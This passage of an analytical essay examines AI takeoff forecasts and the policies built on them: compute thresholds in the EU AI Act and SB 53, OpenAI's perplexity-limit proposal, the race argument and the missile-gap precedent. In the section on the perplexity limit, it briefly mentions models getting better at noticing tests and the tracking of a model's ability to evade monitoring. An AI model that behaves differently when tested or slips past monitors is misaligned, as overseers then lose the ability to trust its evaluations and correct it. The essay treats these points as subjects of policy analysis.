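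Nobody has measured this correlation for takeoff forecasts, but the best-known forecasters do rely on each other. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. That August he discussed timelines with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and publicly recommended Greenblatt's view. Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses the same METR time horizons as the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and Lifland both contributed comments or discussion to a later Redwood post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* These exchanges probably improve the forecasts, but they make agreement between the forecasters less informative.

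Different methods can share errors too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast the Automated Coder from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and got similar dates from all three. Kokotajlo called the results independent and became somewhat more confident. Revenue is a different kind of data, but Kokotajlo chose the settings for all three methods, and the data left plenty of room for choice. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the team expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they might have leaned towards their existing views without realising it. They tried not to look at results before choosing settings, although Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model.

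After METR published its report on Anthropic in November, several prominent people revised their forecasts. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* covers the revisions by the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If METR overestimated how much AI was speeding Anthropic up, the forecasts that relied on its figure will all be too early, so the revisions shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations of METR's findings. These forecasters may still be right to revise their forecasts together, since good evidence should persuade everyone who sees it.

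Forecasters could list the sources that matter most to them and recalculate their dates without the most widely shared one. Whoever collects the forecasts could ask for settings before the forecasters talk to each other, and have different people set up each method.

### A one-page statement of assumptions

A short statement attached to every published result would make all three errors harder to commit. It should answer these questions:

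1. What exactly is the forecast about, and what are the probabilities?
2. What has to be true for the forecast to apply?
3. Which causes does the model leave out, and would each make takeoff faster or slower?
4. Which assumptions change the result most?
5. What is the evidence for each of those assumptions, and how much of it is judgement?
6. What observation would count against the model?

The statement belongs before the result, because readers probably won't find the assumption that determines the answer if they have to look for it in an appendix. Here is how the statement might look for the takeoff part of the AI Futures Model.

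| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, 26% under one year and 43% under three. Lifland's own view: 30% and 60%. |
| Conditions | Someone has built an Automated Coder. Development continues as fast as is technically feasible. |
| Causes left out | AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy (faster). Shortages of training data (probably slower). The time needed to retrain models with new methods (slower; included since August 2026). |
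| Most important assumptions | How quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. |
| Evidence | On taste, early results from one outside test, plus judgement. On ideas, estimates from past software progress, with very wide ranges. |
| What would count against it | AI makes overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 (model too slow). AI matches the best researchers' taste, but progress is no faster a year later (model too fast). |

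In December 2025, the authors would have had to agree on what they were forecasting before they could fill in the second row. Knowing this may be as useful to readers as anything in the statement.

The row on missing causes would also have helped. The first version of the model applied improvements without allowing for the time needed to train a new system, and adding that time in August made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. A reader who knew of the omission could have predicted the direction of the change, though not its size. To allow for other delays that nobody may have listed, Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the model, gives a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks impose a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task.

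The outside test of research taste comes from P-Zero Research. In its early results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at choosing between research options on tasks with checkable answers. This is stronger evidence for a high starting level of taste than for any particular rate of improvement. Lifland sets that rate at 2.3 on the model's scale, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3.

The last row is the hardest to write, because a forecast that gives some chance to everything can survive almost any outcome. Forecasters can get round this by naming events that their model considers very unlikely. In August even the fastest version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated exactly that figure from METR's report and concluded that the model had been wrong. But the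 bottom of METR's range would give only about 1.2 times, so the case against the model depends heavily on METR's central estimate. (The other test in that row is a suggestion, not one of the project's.)

Outsiders can also write a test for someone else's forecast. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's post on that prediction defined the term more precisely and described what progress would have to look like before then.

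### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some forecasters and officials worry that people will stop trusting a number if they hear how uncertain it is. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one with a national sample and one on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment and migration, and saw a figure either alone, with a numerical range, or with a written warning that it was uncertain.

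In experiments, people noticed when numbers were presented as uncertain, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This favours giving numerical probabilities, such as "10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030", over a verbal warning, such as "around 2027, though this is highly uncertain". The evidence is indirect because the experiments used facts about the present, which have much narrower ranges than takeoff forecasts. They also measured trust, not whether people made better decisions.

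The economist Charles Manski argues that false certainty is itself harmful. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticises the US Congressional Budget Office for giving a single figure for how a law will affect the budget over ten years. In 2010, the office estimated that the health-care reforms would cut the deficit by about $140 billion and gave no range, although nobody could know how insurers, employers and patients would respond. Officials who believe such a figure have no reason to fund research that might improve it, or to spread their money across several policies in case it is wrong.

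Manski recommends starting with assumptions that most people accept, reporting the range of answers they allow, and then showing how each stronger assumption narrows that range. In the growth equation, letting β vary between 1.01 and 1.50 gives "after about 17 months, or never". An analyst gets 17 months alone only by fixing β at 1.01. An official may find the wider answer frustrating, but it shows that a plan shouldn't depend on either outcome.

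Stating conditions and uncertainty may not be enough, because readers tend to remember only the date. AI 2027 stressed its uncertainty several times, and newspapers still reported a confident prediction. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment", even though the same article reported that the AI 2027 team now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. A vivid story adds to the problem by making the year seem more probable.

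The objection is strongest against caveats that are not beside the date. Forecasters write their own titles, and "2027 to 2030 if nobody slows down" is short enough for a headline. Journalists might still cut it to 2027, so the full statement is mainly for the fewer people who draft laws and budgets. They can refuse to use a takeoff date until someone has filled in the page, and they can copy the condition into the law or budget itself, where it will stay visible after people forget the forecast.

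## Laws and strategies tied to a model's assumptions

A law can also contain an assumption without stating it as a condition. A forecaster can change an assumption in a model and have a new forecast within minutes, but a legislature may need years to change one in a law, and by then companies have planned around it.

### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, signed in September 2025) both identify the most powerful AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. Both laws share an assumption with Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, that more training compute means more capable AI, though neither threshold comes from a takeoff model. Davidson's model multiplies compute by the gains from better algorithms, while the laws count only raw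 operations.

Two common methods estimate the number of operations in a training run. The first assumes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a short piece of text). A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold and well under California's. The second starts from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they do about 6 × 10^25. Besides the first training run, California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the production of synthetic training data.

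In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to tell the European Commission. It must then test the model, assess and reduce any risks to society as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In California, a developer must publish a report on each new model over the threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

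In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had guessed much higher. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't just leave out the later stages of training. A commenter in the same discussion points out that because Kaplan said "most", the largest models could still have exceeded 10^26.

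If at least one of them is, Anthropic keeps some of its SB 53 duties and loses others, because some apply to the company and others to the individual model.

| Duty under SB 53 | What happens for a model under 10^26, if the company has another model over it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Continues, but the framework needn't cover this model |
| Publish a report when releasing the model | Lapses |
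| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Lapses for this model |
| Report critical safety incidents | Lapses for incidents that involve only this model |
| Protect whistleblowers | Continues, but the act defines catastrophic risk in terms of models over the line |

A company with no model over the line has none of these duties, however capable its AI is.

The EU's law is more robust than California's because it treats compute as evidence of capability, which other evidence can replace, rather than as the definition of a covered model. The developer of a model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations keeps every duty. Below 10^25, the law stops presuming that the model is among the most capable, but a model that matches the most advanced ones still qualifies, and the Commission can designate it using evidence such as benchmark results or the number of business users. Otherwise, the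 developer would lose the safety duties and keep only the basic ones that apply to all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy.

Better algorithms widen this gap. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 months, the rate used earlier for the growth equation, an ability that took 10^26 operations when California's governor signed the act would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. The gap also undermines the act's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence about AI risks for later policies, and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But the act doesn't require a report on a highly capable model that took little compute, even though such a model would show that the threshold is in the wrong place.

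There are still good reasons to use thresholds. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Counting operations also takes little effort, and it spares thousands of small developers from having to prove that their AI is harmless. As a first filter, the threshold only has to identify models worth testing. Both laws also allow for the number to change. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition, and the legislature would then have to act on the recommendation. At the 4.5-month rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls more than sixfold between one annual review and the next.

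The obvious fix is a lower threshold, but that can burden smaller developers. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected on those grounds in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put it about 100 times below leading models, which he associated with 10^27 operations. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that most Claude models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. The concern about small companies is still reasonable, and a revenue test like California's addresses much of it. A low threshold that triggers only duties that are cheap to meet, with a way to bring in capable models below it, seems better than a high threshold or none.

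International agreements could be harder to repair. backslashN worries about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal to slow AI down. It would let companies publish algorithmic advances, assuming inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters will become large enough sooner.

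Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from California's governor, not yet law, that would let the state cap the compute a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Such a cap targets the feedback loop more directly than a training threshold does, but it would weaken in the same way. If the efficiency of running AI also doubled every 4.5 months, a cap fixed in operations would allow twice as much AI research labour after each doubling. To hold that labour constant, the state would have to cut the cap by about 84% a year. Even a fixed cap would still limit experiments, so how much it slowed research would depend on how easily labour can replace compute, which nobody has measured well.

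### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a model's log-perplexity, its error in predicting text before later training, instead of counting operations. Log-perplexity falls when algorithms improve as well as when compute grows, so it avoids the main weakness of counting operations. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks it is a much better basis for pacing AI than compute, for roughly this reason.

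Pachocki argues that unexpected new abilities appear as models' scores on OpenAI's test fall. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more abilities of this importance at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree not to go below some score until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. At the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain calculated, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, so companies may not have long to agree.

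Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed that limits on how far AI may exceed people should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

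The proposal rests on a takeoff forecast. Pachocki thinks AI could bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. If the takeoff came from pretraining, a limit on pretraining would target the right stage. Kaplan mainly objects that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative") give the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

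| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite having nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

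A company could also cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the AI speed limit idea") reports that Kaplan thinks changes to training could make the score look worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that measures tend to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate them. Researchers have trusted perplexity for years partly because they all wanted it to be low, but a company close to the limit would want it to be high.

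Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would lead companies to train smaller models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier for alignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger models have had lower scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These scores are weak support for his objection because models have also got better at noticing tests, as Kaplan acknowledges.

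These objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which isn't quite what OpenAI proposed. Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" and had already conceded that the score misses advances outside pretraining. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants perplexity used alongside other evaluations. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. That is a good reason to watch pretraining if the first limit is meant to keep AI monitorable.

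Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

Kaplan would rather track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. His measures would fit with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. The wait would set a minimum generation time, which rules out a singularity whatever the value of r. Growth could still be very fast if the wait was short, and companies could keep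 using their older models in the meantime.

### The race argument

Strategies can embody assumptions too, and the one with the most at stake is the case for racing to build advanced AI before a rival does. In its usual form, it has five steps:

1. Once AI automates AI research, progress will be very fast.
2. A lead of a few months will therefore grow into one that the rival can't close.
3. The leader will be able to turn its advantage into lasting military or economic dominance.
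4. The rival will keep going whatever we do.
5. So we should go as fast as we can.

The growth equation gives a way to check how a fast takeoff would affect a lead. Suppose two countries have the same software when they automate AI research, but one does it six months before the other, and neither copies anything. With the 4.5-month starting pace and λ at 1.40, the leader's advantage in software efficiency develops like this:

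| Months since the leader automated research | Advantage if r is 1.39 | Advantage if r is 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 8.4 times | about 2.3 times |
| 15 | about 50 times | 2.2 times |

A small lead becomes enormous if r is above 1 and slowly shrinks if r is below 1. The case for racing therefore depends on the same uncertain number as the case for an intelligence explosion. An official who accepts the case for racing is assuming that r is above 1, probably without knowing it.

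Copying weakens the argument further. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. A leader that kept its best models to itself during a takeoff would give rivals less to copy, but a theft like the one in AI 2027 could wipe out its lead in a day. Even a 50-fold software advantage wouldn't immediately make the leader dominant, because weapons and factories take time to build and the rival may already have nuclear weapons.

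Slowing down also might not hand the lead to China. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk estimates that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Even these rough estimates show that "China won't stop" doesn't by itself settle whether the United States can safely slow down, the question Vance couldn't answer in 2025.

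The argument for racing also leaves out whether the winner could control the AI it had built. A fast takeoff would make winning so valuable, but it would also make it harder to win safely because there would be less time to test each advance. Anyone who relies on a fast takeoff to justify a race has to explain how the safety work would keep up.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress set up and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which it described as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It called for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power, and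 that China was racing towards AGI. The recommendation included no estimate of how fast takeoff would be or how long a lead would have to be to matter.

Without such an estimate, a government has no clear point at which to stop racing. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer, and Qian found that in practice the answer seemed to be the larger the better. Amodei, who wants to pace AI development, also says that the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. A government that took this seriously would need to say how many months of lead it considers enough.

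### The missile gap

The United States has raced a rival based on a forecast before. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958, a US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the resulting "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

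By September 1961, American analysts had satellite photographs and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was four.

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership made a maximum effort, but politicians read it as a prediction of what the factories would produce. The people who might have corrected them had reasons not to. Nikita Khrushchev was boasting about Soviet missiles, the US Air Force wanted more of its own, and President Eisenhower couldn't publish evidence from secret spy flights. Qian finds a similar mistake in American views of Chinese AI, which often treat ambitions as achievements and resources as capabilities.

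Correcting the estimate didn't undo its effects. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders, now far behind and humiliated over Cuba, built up their own force, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans. The false forecast was only one cause of these buildups, since both countries had other reasons to arm.

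The precedent doesn't show that fears about China are false. ChinaTalk puts Chinese companies months behind, not a hundredfold behind. AI progress is also harder to count than missiles, because satellites can't photograph algorithms. But the precedent is a reason to ask whether an estimate of a rival's progress describes what the rival is doing or what it could do, and to fund better evidence before funding the race.

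### GPT-5 as evidence against takeoff

Officials can draw conclusions just as quickly from a disappointing release. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users thought it a smaller advance than the company had led them to expect. Within days Sacks, then still at the White House, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other, whereas he understood the takeoff theory to mean that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong.

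GPT-5 was a poor test of whether takeoff would be fast. Even AI 2027 did not predict a takeoff by August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, roughly on trend. Suppose someone thought fast and slow takeoffs were equally likely, and gave a disappointing release that summer a 50% chance if takeoff would be fast and a 60% chance if it would be slow. After the release, their probability of a fast takeoff should have dropped from 50% to about 45%. Fifteen months after the release, the best public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours on METR's revised tasks.

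Sacks was right that the companies were close together. That is evidence about the size of leads before AI automates research, but the table above shows that it would be weak evidence about leads afterwards if r is above 1.

He concluded that vigorous competition was healthy, helped America win the AI race and avoided centralised control. But the administration had already favoured light regulation in its July AI Action Plan, and Nvidia had announced that month that it expected to resume some chip sales to China. GPT-5's reception gave officials another argument for what they were already doing. There is no good evidence that it changed a decision, so it's hard to say it misled them under the definition used here. It would, however, have misled anyone who put off preparing for automated research because of it.

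Sacks's arguments also fit together only loosely. If takeoff is slow, a lead of a few months stays that size. There may still be good reasons to want American companies ahead, such as exports or military uses, but they would justify ordinary competition but not the risks of a race to superintelligence.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He later revised the pace to a doubling every two years. By the 1990s the industry was publishing roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would require and when. Equipment makers built their machines to be ready by those dates, and chipmakers assumed their competitors would meet them. Moore said his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling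 prophecy, because any company that didn't keep up the pace would fall behind.

A takeoff forecast could likewise help bring about what it predicts, by attracting money and researchers or by convincing a government that its rival is about to win. It could also turn out wrong partly because people believed it. Faisal reports that in late November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. If enough companies do this, the forecasts that worried them will be wrong.

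The response to a forecast can change how accurate it turns out to be. Suppose a forecaster announces that AI will automate its own research in x years. If the announcement mainly attracts investment, the actual wait might be 3 + x/2 years. If it mainly prompts governments to step in, the wait might be 9 − x/2 years. A forecast of six years would come true in both cases, but a forecast of two years would lead to a wait of four years in the first case and eight in the second. The two-year forecast would be two or six years too early, and neither error would measure how well the forecaster understood AI research.

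Belief in a forecast can help make it come true only within limits. Moore's law held for decades because physics allowed it, and the industry stopped publishing its international roadmap in 2016 as shrinking transistors became much harder. A confident forecast of takeoff can likewise increase the number of chips and researchers working on AI, but it can't change how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Fewer such limits apply to the effects of fearing a takeoff, since a company can stop a training run whatever the returns to research are.

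## Which way forecasts have erred and what each error costs

In the 18 months to October 2026, AI progressed faster than most forecasts predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

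| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
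| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected more than most forecasters on the two benchmarks, so typical forecasts were even further off. The biggest miss was in mathematics. The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

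He gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the next equivalent step is another doubling to 8%, not a two-point rise to 6%.

The six misses in the table are largely one surprise counted several times, since someone who had expected the 2024 pace to continue would have avoided most of them. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may err in the other direction and prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

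Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have sometimes been much too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. In a 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he called this "way early". When readings became cheaper, hospitals did more scans. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. But he was closer to right about the technology, and he says regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems that read scans. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues more generally that AI has improved as fast as some people predicted but has not yet transformed the world as others expected. A labour ministry and a security agency could therefore use the same record to correct their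 forecasts in opposite directions.

### AI 2027's pace and its authors' revisions

AI 2027 has been one of the more accurate forecasts, but it predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project regularly compares the scenario with events. In April 2026 it put the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and by August it had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a milestone placed 21 months after publication would arrive after 28 months.

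The predictions behind the average differed widely in accuracy. The scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion by then. But the scenario's worst miss was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. China also hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, though it does in the scenario. The grading covers only the period before the scenario's takeoff, which starts in 2027, so a good grade wouldn't show that the scenario is right about what follows.

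The authors' own forecasts have moved in both directions. During 2025 they moved later. In 2026 their medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The change in April came partly from new data. METR had revised its test in a way that showed faster growth, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The August dates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the authors began in August to assume explicitly that nobody slows AI down.

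Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should already have done so. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests bias. By that standard, the surveys of AI researchers do worse than AI 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Prediction markets and compute-based models have also moved earlier over the past five years. A series of real surprises could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove bias, but it fits Todd's finding.

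Sarma and colleagues also think that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters little in practice compared with the general shift towards earlier dates. That seems right for deciding whether to prepare at all, but it's less convincing for an agency that needs two years to hire and train people, since the three-year difference may determine whether it is ready in time.

### What the record says about takeoff speed

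Nobody can score forecasts of takeoff speed yet, because no takeoff has happened. The record above mostly covers AI's capabilities and revenue, and we can't infer from either how quickly AI will improve once it does AI research itself.

Suppose two forecasters both expected the Automated Coder in 2032, and it arrives in 2028. One thinks superintelligence will follow within a year, and the other thinks it will take ten. Both were off by the same four years, so that error doesn't help anyone choose between their takeoff forecasts.

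Capabilities can beat a forecast for reasons that have little to do with takeoff. A company might buy more chips than people expected, or find a better way to train models on problems with checkable answers. Either would raise its models' FrontierMath scores without showing whether the returns to research are above 1. Revenue is even weaker evidence, because it also depends on prices, competition and demand. Anthropic could earn $65 billion a year from AI even if its research was about to run into sharply diminishing returns.

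The record offers some indirect evidence about takeoff. If Lifland is right that early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, milestones arriving early should make a fast takeoff somewhat more likely. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed bears more directly on takeoff, although a one-off jump could explain it. But it would be a mistake to speed up every takeoff forecast by the average miss on benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be accurate on short, well-defined questions and poor on long, vague ones. They cite a study of 95 older predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

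To score takeoff forecasts better, someone has to organise the tests in advance. Until those tests produce results, governments have to decide what to do without knowing how fast takeoff would be.

### The argument from unequal costs

A common answer is that they should plan for a fast takeoff anyway, because being unprepared for one would cost far more than preparing needlessly. Written out, the argument goes like this:

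1. There is a real chance that takeoff will be fast.
2. A fast takeoff would do great damage to a country that hadn't prepared.
3. Preparation would prevent much of that damage.
4. Preparation costs little, even if takeoff turns out to be slow.
5. Preparation takes time, so it has to start before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be.
6. So governments should plan for a fast takeoff.

In Sarma and colleagues' version of the argument, a country that prepares in the 2020s for AI that doesn't arrive until 2050 has only invested early in testing, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway. The argument also depends on preparation preventing much of the damage from a fast takeoff, a claim that usually gets less attention than how likely or how bad such a takeoff would be. A possible loss of a trillion dollars doesn't justify spending ten billion on a programme that wouldn't prevent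 any of it.

If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, B is the loss that a measure would avoid in one, and C is the measure's cost, the measure is worth its cost when

p × B > C

or in other words when p is above C/B, the break-even chance. The table applies this to three measures, with invented numbers in billions of dollars. Suppose a government's best estimate of p is 10%. The last three columns give the expected benefit minus the cost if that estimate is five times too high, right, or five times too low.

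| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided in a fast takeoff | Break-even chance | Net value if p is 2% | If p is 10% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI testers and collect incident reports | 1 | 100 | 1% | +1 | +9 | +49 |
| Strengthen power grids, hospitals and networks against AI attacks | 20 | 400 | 5% | −12 | +20 | +180 |
| Stop all frontier training for several years | 300 | 1,000 | 30% | −280 | −200 | +200 |

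Hiring testers is worthwhile whether the chance is 2%, 10% or 50%, so the government could be wrong by a factor of five and still make the right choice. Strengthening infrastructure is worthwhile at 10% but not at 2%, and stopping frontier training is worthwhile only at 50%. In general, a measure is still worthwhile after a fivefold overestimate if its break-even chance is less than a fifth of the estimate.

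With these numbers, and the same probability of a fast takeoff in each case, "plan for the fast case" is good advice about testers, uncertain advice about infrastructure and bad advice about a long halt. Other numbers would change the ranking. For example, someone who thinks a fast takeoff could kill everyone would estimate a much larger loss avoided by a halt, and might be right.

The measures also overlap. If the testers and the stronger infrastructure would prevent some of the same damage, a government that has already hired the testers gains less from the infrastructure. Suppose the infrastructure would then avoid a further 300 instead of 400. Its break-even chance would rise from 5% to about 7%. Officials who add up the full benefit of every measure will count some of it twice and spend too much.

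### Objections to planning for the fast case

Sarma and colleagues object that, taken to extremes, this reasoning can justify almost any spending on safety, because the next billion might always prevent some catastrophe. If someone counts human extinction as an infinite loss, any chance above zero justifies any cost.

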